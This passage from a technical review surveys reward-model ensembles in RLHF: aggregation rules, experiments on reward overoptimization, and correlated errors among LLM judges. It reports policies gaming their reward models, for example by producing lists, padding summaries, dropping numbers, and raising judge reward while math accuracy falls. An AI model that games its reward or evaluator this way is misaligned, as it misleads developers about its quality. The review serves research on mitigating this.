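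Averaging weights should reduce the influence of features that only a few runs learn, which often come from memorizing mistaken labels. In an experiment with a quarter of the labels reversed, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than averaging the scores did. But a misleading feature that every run learns keeps its full influence under either method.

**Merging experts.** Fu and Xue create variety within a single training run. They start with a *mixture of experts*, a network in which some layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts. Each of these layers has eight experts, which begin as identical copies. One, the shared expert, processes every token (a word or part of a word), while a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven. After training on human preferences, Fu and Xue merge the eight into one block by taking a weighted average of their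 parameters. The shared expert usually counts for 75% of the average, and the other seven split the remaining 25% in proportions fitted on 1,000 comparisons.

Training took about 2 hours, half as long as for four separate reward models. Merging the experts cut the time to score a batch from 914 to 382 milliseconds, the same as for an ordinary reward model. But the experts lose much of the possible diversity because they begin as copies, learn from the same comparisons in the same run and share the rest of the network. As with WARM, the merged model gives no measure of disagreement. Fu and Xue describe it as an approximation inspired by ensembles.

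### Deriving a rule from a distribution of rewards

The usual aggregation rules began as practical choices. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive several of them from one principle in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They treat the reward for an output as a probability distribution p, not a single number. An ensemble gives a simple version of p in which each member's score is equally likely.

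To get a cautious score, they imagine an adversary who replaces p with a more pessimistic distribution Q. The adversary tries to make the expected reward as low as possible but pays a cost for moving away from p, equal to β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The best choice for the adversary is to multiply the probability of each reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescale the results to add up to 1. Substituting this Q into the expected reward plus the cost gives

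R = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the original distribution p. For answer B with β = 1, the adversary puts 53% of the weight on the score of 0.2, 44% on 0.4 and only 3% on 3.0. The expected reward falls to 0.38, the cost adds 0.29, and the final score is 0.67. The next table shows how the result changes with β.

| β | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching infinity (the mean) | 1.00 | 1.20 | B |
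| 10 | 1.00 | 1.12 | B |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.30 | A |
| Approaching 0 (the minimum) | 0.90 | 0.20 | A |

A very large β penalizes changes to the distribution so heavily that the adversary leaves it unchanged, and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to 0, there is almost no penalty, so the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and the formula gives the minimum.

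If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β). This is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with λ = 1/(2β), so the penalty of 0.5 in the earlier example corresponds to β = 1. But B's scores are far from normally distributed. The variance penalty gives B 0.39, while the exact formula gives 0.67, because the variance penalty lowers the result as much for a score far above the mean as for one equally far below it. The rules that Hahami and colleagues recover do not include the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

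The variance penalty can push the combined score below every member's score, which no weighted average of those scores could do. Hahami and colleagues calculate the variance by dividing the sum of squared distances by k − 1 instead of k, a standard correction for small samples. This raises B's variance from 1.63 to 2.44 and lowers its penalized score to −0.02, although no member scored it below 0.2. They still recommend the penalty as the default for small ensembles, because it is hard to infer the shape of a distribution from a few scores. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five members.

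Hahami and colleagues also propose setting λ without tuning, by using the same β as in the KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. This can make the variance penalty extremely large. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 in some runs, which would make λ 50, compared with the 0.1 and 0.5 they used. With that λ, B's score would fall to about −80, while the exact formula would give 0.21.

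The derivation allows for separate values of β, and Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for poor calibration. Their paper reports no training runs, so their default remains untested in practice.

Uncertainty can also raise the reward. The same paper starts instead from Bayesian inference without an adversary and derives β log E[e^(r/β)], which is never below the mean. With β = 1, B's score would be 2.03 and A's would be 1.00. The argument for the pessimistic version is that a policy in training tends to find outputs that the reward model overrates, so high but uncertain scores are more likely to be mistakes.

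A single reward model can also produce a distribution of rewards, without an ensemble. Hahami and colleagues describe Bayesian methods that estimate a mean and a variance from one pass through the network. Another approach trains the reward model to predict quantiles of the reward and optimizes the policy against the lower quantiles.

Uncertainty estimates from any of these methods are useful only if they are high where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Ordinary comparisons make this difficult because they record a choice made with 51% confidence the same way as one made with 99%. Hahami and colleagues recommend collecting confidence levels with each choice and training with the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the predicted probability and the recorded confidence.

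## What ensembles do to overoptimization in experiments

In late 2023, Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. published the first detailed tests of whether ensembles prevent overoptimization in language models. Both found that ensembles usually produced better policies than single reward models did. But Coste et al. concluded that cautious aggregation rules can practically eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein et al. found several undesirable behaviors that even their best ensembles rewarded. Both used models that are very small by the standards of 2026. Since then, researchers have mostly used ensembles as a baseline for newer methods, with mixed results.

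### A test with a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the better one. In a second version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of these labels. They then trained five reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments, and optimized the policy against one model at a time or all five together.

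Under best-of-n, with n as high as 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score above the average result of the five single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages can't be compared with gains in other papers because the score's zero point is arbitrary. With clean labels, none of the three aggregation rules (mean, minimum and variance penalty) led to overoptimization. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used the minimum or the variance penalty.

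Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum score across the ensemble and penalizing variance each reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to stop it, which made the final policy considerably worse. A strong KL penalty discourages good changes along with bad ones, whereas a penalty for disagreement mainly affects outputs that the reward models score differently.

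Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of the five members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was moving towards outputs that some members overrated.

Ensembles of four worked noticeably better than ensembles of three, while a fifth member added little. Most reasonable weights for the variance penalty worked well. Ensembles also kept an advantage when the researchers changed the amount of training data or used reward models with 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as large as the policy. Coste and colleagues therefore see ensembles as complementing larger reward models rather than replacing them.

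The evidence comes from one dataset and one policy model. The main reinforcement learning comparison averages three training runs, but most of the others use only one. In the main comparison, the researchers chose each method's KL penalty by its final gold score, a score that developers working with real people would not have. They left open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep collecting feedback and retraining the reward model while the policy learns.

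### A test with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant. In a third task, the reward models scored summaries of news articles for factual consistency with the articles. For each task and model size, the researchers combined 25 reward models into two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a *fine-tuning ensemble* all start from the same pretrained model, while each member of a *pretraining ensemble* starts from a different one.

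Two models judged the resulting policies. One was a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences as the ensemble members. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those preferences and was prompted to choose the better answer. The table shows how often the larger reward model preferred the best-of-n output to an output from the starting policy. The ensembles averaged their members' scores, and n was 64 for summaries and 32 for the assistant.

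| Task | Size of each reward model | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

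Pretraining ensembles did best in every row. On summaries with the largest reward models, they reduced the share of comparisons that the new output failed to win from 14.7% to 10%. PaLM 2 also rated the single models significantly worse than the ensembles on both tasks. Its ratings significantly favored pretraining ensembles on summaries but did not differ significantly between the types of ensemble on the assistant task.

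A single larger reward model can bring a similar gain to an ensemble. A pretraining ensemble of five reward models with 770 million parameters each (3.85 billion in total) won 85.0% of the summary comparisons, while a single model with 3 billion parameters won 85.3%. On the assistant task the ensemble was slightly ahead, at 79.2% to 77.9%. A fine-tuning ensemble of the same size did worse than the single larger model on both tasks. Developers who already have a larger pretrained model may therefore gain as much by using it as by combining several smaller ones.

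The aggregation rule mattered much less than in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. With the largest pretraining ensemble, the win rate on summaries was 90.0% for the mean, 89.5% for the mean minus the standard deviation, 88.9% for the median and 88.3% for the minimum. Cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with some of the smaller reward models.

In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each strength of KL penalty. The table shows the larger reward model's average score for summaries, again with the mean as the aggregation rule. A score that falls as the penalty weakens is a sign of overoptimization.

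| Size of each reward model | KL penalty | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

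With the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty lowered the score in all three columns, but least for the pretraining ensemble. With the middle size, only the pretraining ensemble continued to improve. With the largest, no score in the table fell. But under PaLM 2, which judged only policies trained with the largest reward models, win rates still declined as policies moved further from the start. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models can overestimate a policy's quality.

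### Habits that no ensemble stopped

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five dramatic changes in what the trained policies wrote. They then measured each change during training with a pretraining ensemble of 770-million-parameter models.

| Task | Change during training | Comparison with the human preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | About half of the answers became lists | About 8% of answers were lists, whether preferred or rejected |
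| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries were only slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | The longest sequence of text shared with the post doubled | People slightly favoured copying |
| News summaries | Summaries became shorter | – |
| News summaries | Fewer summaries included numbers | – |

Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so there was no clear reason in the preference data for the assistant to produce six times as many. The increase doesn't prove that the assistant got worse, since a list can be a good answer. With the Reddit summaries, training exaggerated a real but slight preference. The news summaries became less likely to contain errors because they left out details such as numbers.

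Policies trained on single members of the ensemble developed the same patterns. On the assistant task, three of the five single models led to about as many lists as the ensemble did. The members all gave these features high rewards, so combining their scores did not discourage the policy from using them. For news summaries, ensembles of either kind improved results only slightly. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models led to the same simple strategy of writing very little.

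### Why the two groups reached different conclusions

The difference in labels probably explains much of the disagreement. Coste and colleagues added errors by flipping labels at random, which doesn't consistently favour any kind of answer. People's errors can follow patterns, such as preferring longer text, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same pattern. An ensemble is better suited to random errors because they are less likely to affect all its members in the same way.

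The gold design also hides any bias in the gold model, such as a tendency to score lists higher, because the same model supplies the labels and evaluates the trained policy. Coste and colleagues based their conclusions mainly on gold scores. Eisenstein and colleagues used a judge that had not provided the labels and compared the policy's outputs with the human data, which let them find patterns that scores alone could hide.

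The training procedures differed too. Coste and colleagues tracked scores over runs of 3,000 PPO steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy for 20,000 steps, roughly until it stopped improving on its training objective. They point out that a policy measured partway through a run may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at that distance from the starting policy. Longer training also gives a policy more time to find flaws in the reward model.

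With best-of-n, by contrast, Coste and colleagues optimized further than Eisenstein and colleagues. Drawing 12,500 outputs, as Coste and colleagues did, moves the distribution by a KL divergence of 8.4, while drawing 64, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, moves it by only 3.2. Eisenstein and colleagues may have stopped too early to see the mean fail, which may be why it worked well for them but failed for Coste and colleagues.

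The choice of random seeds can't explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic. Their reward models differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and ensembles of that kind did worse in the other study, so this choice should have made their results worse. Neither group changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The two sets of results are compatible if ensembles remove many of the errors that differ between reward models but leave the errors they share.

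### Ensembles against newer defences

Ensembles are now a standard baseline. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares its method, BSPO, with minimum and variance-penalty ensembles, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also includes an ensemble among its baselines. Researchers may put less effort into tuning these baselines than their own methods.

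Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tried to improve a single reward model instead of combining several. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each output into an internal representation before scoring it. It is trained to keep information that predicts which output people preferred, with a penalty for keeping anything else. Ideally, this removes irrelevant features such as length, which a policy could otherwise exploit.

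The researchers used PPO to train four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 then compared answers from policies trained with InfoRM to answers from policies trained with other methods. The table shows InfoRM's average lead over each method across the four models, calculated from the published results as the percentage of comparisons InfoRM won minus the percentage it lost, so a smaller lead means a stronger competing method.

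| Competitor | Lead on helpfulness prompts | Lead on harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 47 | 60 |
| Single reward model with KL penalty | 54 | 0 |
| Ensemble, mean | 21 | 33 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 27 | 35 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 26 | 38 |
| WARM (averaged weights) | 41 | 44 |

InfoRM beat all three ensembles on both kinds of prompt, but the ensembles came much closer to it than an ordinary single reward model did. Of the three rules for combining scores, the mean did best on average, as it did for Eisenstein and colleagues. WARM did worse than all three ensembles.

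On harmlessness prompts, however, a single reward model with a KL penalty did much better than the ensembles and matched InfoRM. On helpfulness prompts, the same penalty limited the policy's improvement. Miao and colleagues appear to have trained the ensembles without a KL penalty, although Coste and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning needs both an ensemble and a penalty. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well an ensemble with a small penalty would have done.

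The result also depends on the mix of training prompts. The main experiments used equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Miao and colleagues also tested a mix with twice as many helpfulness prompts, which makes overoptimization less severe. InfoRM then led both the ensemble and the single model with a KL penalty by 33 points on harmlessness, so the KL penalty no longer had its large advantage over the ensemble.

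### Ensembles of the same total size

Memory limits ensembles in practice, so a fair comparison may require smaller members. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compared single reward models with ensembles of three smaller ones to control total size, and applied the variance penalty to the ensembles. They tested them with a gold design on Reddit summaries and general instructions from the AlpacaFarm benchmark.

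They also tested three methods that don't need an ensemble. BSPO changes how the reward model is trained to make it more robust. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from one reward model's internal representation of an output. The estimate is high if the representation is unlike those in the training data. AdvPO then trains the policy against the most pessimistic scoring layer within a plausible range. It chooses one layer for all the policy's outputs together, whereas an ensemble penalty treats each output separately, so AdvPO is less pessimistic overall.

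The third method, SignCert-PO, is the researchers' own. The reinforcement learning algorithm in these experiments, Dr.GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's *advantage*, A. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an advantage with the wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

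SignCert-PO calculates how much the weights of the scoring layer would have to change to reverse the sign of an answer's advantage, A. This margin is Δ = |A|/d, where d is the distance between the answer's internal representation and the group's average. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where a larger ε makes the method more cautious. For example, if two answers both have an advantage of 0.2, but d is 2 for the first and 8 for the second, their margins are 0.1 and 0.025. With ε at 0.05, the multipliers are 0.5 and −1, so the first answer counts half as much as usual and the second becomes less likely. An answer far from the group's average therefore needs a larger advantage before the policy learns to repeat it.

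The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Starting policy | Single reward model | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
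| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

On summaries, the ensemble did worse than the single reward model with all four policies, and it left the Pythia 1B policy worse than at the start. On instructions, training against a single reward model lowered the win rate. The ensemble prevented most or all of this damage, but it left the policies only about where they had started. SignCert-PO improved on the starting policy in every case.

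The small size of the ensemble members may explain part of the poor result on summaries. Coste and colleagues kept each reward model the same size as they added more, so their ensembles had five times as many parameters as the single models. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ono and colleagues report that larger members did not help with Pythia 1B. The ensemble also had only three members, and Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable improvement from adding a fourth.

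Four of the six ensemble results come from a single training run. The researchers chose each method's settings by its win rate under the gold model, so all the methods benefited from information developers would not normally have.

With these smaller members, the ensemble took about 7.5 seconds per training step on Pythia 1B, about the same as the single model and SignCert-PO, while AdvPO took 10.9 seconds. SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty, since its gold score also collapsed when the penalty was very weak (0.001).

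### Fewer bad runs without a higher average

An ensemble can also make training more reliable. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* tests this with ten reward models of 2 billion parameters each and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the policy. The method multiplies the KL penalty for each output by the variance of the ten scores, so the policy can change more freely where the reward models agree. For example, an output that has become ten times more likely loses 2.3 points of reward if the variance is 1, but 9.2 points if it is 4.

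The researchers trained 80 policies this way and 80 with ordinary PPO, then scored them with a larger reward model. Ordinary PPO left 29% of its policies worse than the starting policy, compared with 5% for the variance-based penalty. The average scores were 0.31 and 0.34, a difference that is not statistically significant. A developer who can afford only one large training run may still value the lower risk.

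Both groups of policies used the mean of the ten scores as their reward, so the experiment tests whether using disagreement helps, not whether an ensemble is better than a single model. If the variance was usually above 1, the method also applied a stronger KL penalty overall. A comparison with an equally strong ordinary penalty would show how much of the benefit came from applying the penalty selectively.

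### Panels of language-model judges

Language-model judges can also form ensembles. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned to solve school mathematics problems without access to the correct answers. Four language models evaluated each solution, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes". One evaluator was the policy's own model, and the other three came from different model families and did not change during training.

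The averaged reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, and the policy's accuracy improved at first. With further training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. This is unusually clear evidence of overoptimization, because a mathematical answer is right or wrong regardless of another model's opinion. The evaluators were also more varied than those in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, where the members differed only in their random seeds. Including the policy's own model may have made the panel easier to exploit, but the paper concludes that using several evaluators is not enough to prevent overoptimization.

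Uncertainty estimates can still improve the reward from a judge. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) studies rubric-based rewards, in which a judge checks an answer against several criteria. A baseline called a sampling ensemble, which accounts for uncertainty about each criterion, led to better policies than weighting all criteria equally. With the language model GLM 4 9B as the policy, it raised the win rate on Arena Hard by a relative 28%, to 38.4%. The paper's own method of estimating uncertainty reached 48.7%.

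### Human judgment of the final policies

People did very little of the judging of these policies. Coste and colleagues, Ono and colleagues, and the GPT-2 experiment used gold or larger reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2 as well as a reward model, and Miao and colleagues used GPT-4. Human preferences affected the results mainly through training data. Eisenstein and colleagues and Miao and colleagues trained their reward models on people's choices, and Coste and colleagues used a gold model trained on such choices.

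The exception is the AdvPO paper, in which Zhang, Ton and colleagues used what they call human-assisted evaluation to compare AdvPO's policies with those from standard PPO and from earlier methods that penalize uncertainty. The results favoured AdvPO, but it uses a single reward model, so they support an alternative to ensembles.

Model judges often agree with people, but they may share some of the biases that a policy learns to exploit. Frick and colleagues collected blind votes on policies that differed only in the reward model used to train them, and researchers could use the same method to test ensembles more directly. Comparing a policy trained on a single reward model with one trained on an ensemble would take far fewer votes than their comparison of nine policies.

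## Errors that all members of an ensemble share

The ensemble did not eliminate the lists and padded summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found, because every member rewarded them. An ensemble can remove less error when its members' errors are more strongly correlated.

### What correlation does to an average

Suppose J members score the same outputs, and each member's error is its score minus the output's true quality. Assume that the errors average zero and all have the same variance, σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors. The mean error is the sum of the J errors divided by J, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by J². That sum contributes J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ²:

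Var(mean error) = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

If the errors are uncorrelated, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/J. An ensemble with correlated errors has the same variance as a smaller number of independent members:

Effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The denominator equals Jρ + (1 − ρ), which is at least Jρ because ρ is at most 1. The effective number of members therefore can't exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive. At a correlation of 0.5, ten members are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly fewer than 2.

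### Nine judges that count as two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine language-model judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read pairs of statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

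The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. At the same correlation, five judges are equivalent to about 2 independent judges, and no number of judges could be equivalent to more than about 2.6.

All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Their average error rate was 32%. Nine judges who erred independently at that rate would all be right on about 29 items and all be wrong on practically none. The majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns, the majority vote was correct on about 94%. When all nine judges gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time.

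Hard items could explain some of this, because every judge is more likely to fail on them. Kohli's simulation allowed for difficulty by grouping items according to how much people had disagreed, but this accounted for only 7% of the gap between simulated and actual votes. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. Questionable labels may also explain some of it, because if the majority label is wrong, all the judges who answer correctly appear to make the same mistake.

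The results were similar on two other datasets of this kind, with effective numbers of 2.35 and 2.48. Kohli also had the judges choose the better of two answers on 1,000 items from RewardBench, which is closer to what a reward model does. On this task, the nine judges had an effective number of 1.99. The best single judge beat the majority vote by 95.5% to 92.7%, but identifying the best judge requires labels. Asking the judges to reason step by step on the original task raised the correlation to 0.456.

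Ensembles with the same effective number can differ in how often all their members fail at once, because the effective number describes only the variance of an average. Suppose three members are each wrong on two of four outputs, and no two members' errors are correlated. In one case, all three are wrong on one output, and each is the only one wrong on one of the other three. In another case, exactly two members are wrong on each of three outputs, a different pair each time, and none is wrong on the fourth. The error rates and correlations are the same in both cases, but all three members fail together on a quarter of the outputs in the first case and on none in the second.

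*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models all fail together. Chen also gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. Shared errors are especially dangerous in a reward ensemble because optimization favours outputs that all the members overrate.

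### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the case where each member's error has two independent parts: c, which is the same for all members, and u, which is that member's own. Averaging leaves c unchanged and reduces only the variance of u:

Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

If disagreement is the variance of the members' scores on one output, its expected value is

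Expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

The shared part of the error moves every score by the same amount, so it does not appear in the second formula. Disagreement therefore measures only the part that averaging reduces. The mean can be badly wrong even when the members agree closely, and wide disagreement does not rule out an accurate mean.

Suppose three members score a bad answer at 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, although its true quality is 0. Their mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is only 0.08. Subtracting the standard deviation leaves 1.92, and taking the minimum gives 1.9. A better answer, with a true quality of 1.0 and scores of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, loses to the bad one under the mean, the median, the minimum and both disagreement penalties.

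No other rule based on these scores can reliably solve the problem, because a good answer could receive exactly the same ones:

| Answer | True quality | Members' errors | Members' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0 | 0.0, 0.1, −0.1 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 |
| Bad | 0.0 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 |

Afrin and Shihab's general proof works the same way. Adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every member's error changes neither the scores nor anything calculated from them. Detecting a shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise. Eisenstein and colleagues give a real example in which every member gives a positive score to a long reply that fails to address the user's request. Low disagreement is not evidence that a score is right, though high disagreement may be useful for choosing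 what to label.

### How a larger search raises the risk

Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how much an ensemble that averages its members' scores can be expected to overstate the quality of the output that best-of-n selects. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the limit is √(2v log n), where v is the variance of the mean error. This leaves out a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect which output is selected.

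The table applies this formula to members whose errors have a variance of 1. The middle column uses the correlation that Kohli measured.

| Outputs searched | One member | Nine members, correlation 0.391 | Nine independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.35 | 1.59 | 0.78 |
| 256 | 3.33 | 2.26 | 1.11 |
| 4,096 | 4.08 | 2.76 | 1.36 |

Going from 16 outputs to 256 raises the limit by only 41%, but that is enough to make the limit for nine correlated members almost the same as the limit for one member with 16 outputs. Adding more members with the same correlation would hardly help, because v can't fall below 0.391.

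These are upper limits, and the actual overstatement may be much smaller. The limit on lost quality, compared with the best output in the search, is twice as high. Both limits assume that the errors keep the same distribution throughout the search, so Afrin and Shihab don't extend them to reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps changing.

### An audit of five reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles on school mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Five reward models from three model families scored the solutions, and the researchers compared all 31 combinations of these reward models. They then tried six ways of choosing a solution on 120 test problems. For 44 of those problems, at least one of the 32 solutions was correct.

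| Rule | Problems with a correct choice |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE, which infers shared biases from the pattern of scores | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on how the members' errors vary together | 13 |

No rule for combining the scores was clearly better than the plain mean. The differences were only one to three problems, well within the margin of error. Compared with using one reward model, using all five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, averaged over the possible single models (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced the overstatement of the chosen solution's score by 0.107, a much clearer effect (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.139). An ensemble can therefore reduce overstatement considerably without making the choices much better.

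The audit covers one task and one weak generator. Only about 3% of the solutions were correct, so the comparison of rules depends on very few problems. Afrin and Shihab used 80 further problems to try to calculate a guaranteed limit on the errors. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so every guarantee was as wide as the score scale allowed. They estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs of solutions.

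### Models of different origin

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested whether choosing members from different companies makes their errors differ, using language-model judges on RewardBench. Kohli and Chen also compared models from the same family with models from different families. The table shows the average correlation between two models' errors.

| Comparison | Same family or company | Different families or companies |
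|---|---|---|
| Kohli, pairs of statements | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Whether two models come from the same company makes little difference to how strongly they correlate. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

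In a larger study with similar results, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often, but more accurate models also agreed on them more often, even across companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure of similarity and also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve.

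The frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested fit this trend. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three are equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* lists flawed questions, common misconceptions and pretraining biases as possible explanations for wrong answers that GPT and Claude models shared, although its sample had only 46 questions.

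The errors of frontier judges and small open models were much less correlated, at 0.07. Adding five open models to six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, because the open models were much less accurate. On a dataset of safety judgments, where the frontier judges had little advantage over the open models, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%.

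Voting can even discard correct answers that some members give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so that option often won the vote.

Most of this evidence concerns general language models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for specific biases and found that an ensemble could balance only some of them. The oldest model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalized them, so averaging could cancel part of this bias. But all five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a note of uncertainty. All five also tended to side with the user. On questions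 they otherwise ranked correctly, they favoured a wrong answer in 24–63% of cases if the user had suggested it.

Three of the five came from the same developer and training procedure, so a more varied set might share fewer biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives some support for this. It found systematically different values in reward models built on Llama and Gemma, even after controlling for the preference data. Mixing base models could balance such differences, but not biases in the preference data.

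### Checkable answers and fresh human labels

Automatic checks can supply outside evidence where a task allows them. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much more reliable model judges are when such a check is possible in principle. Five model judges and three people rated answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The researchers compared each judge's ratings, and each person's in turn, with the average of two other people's ratings. The correlations in the table are calculated from the angles they report.

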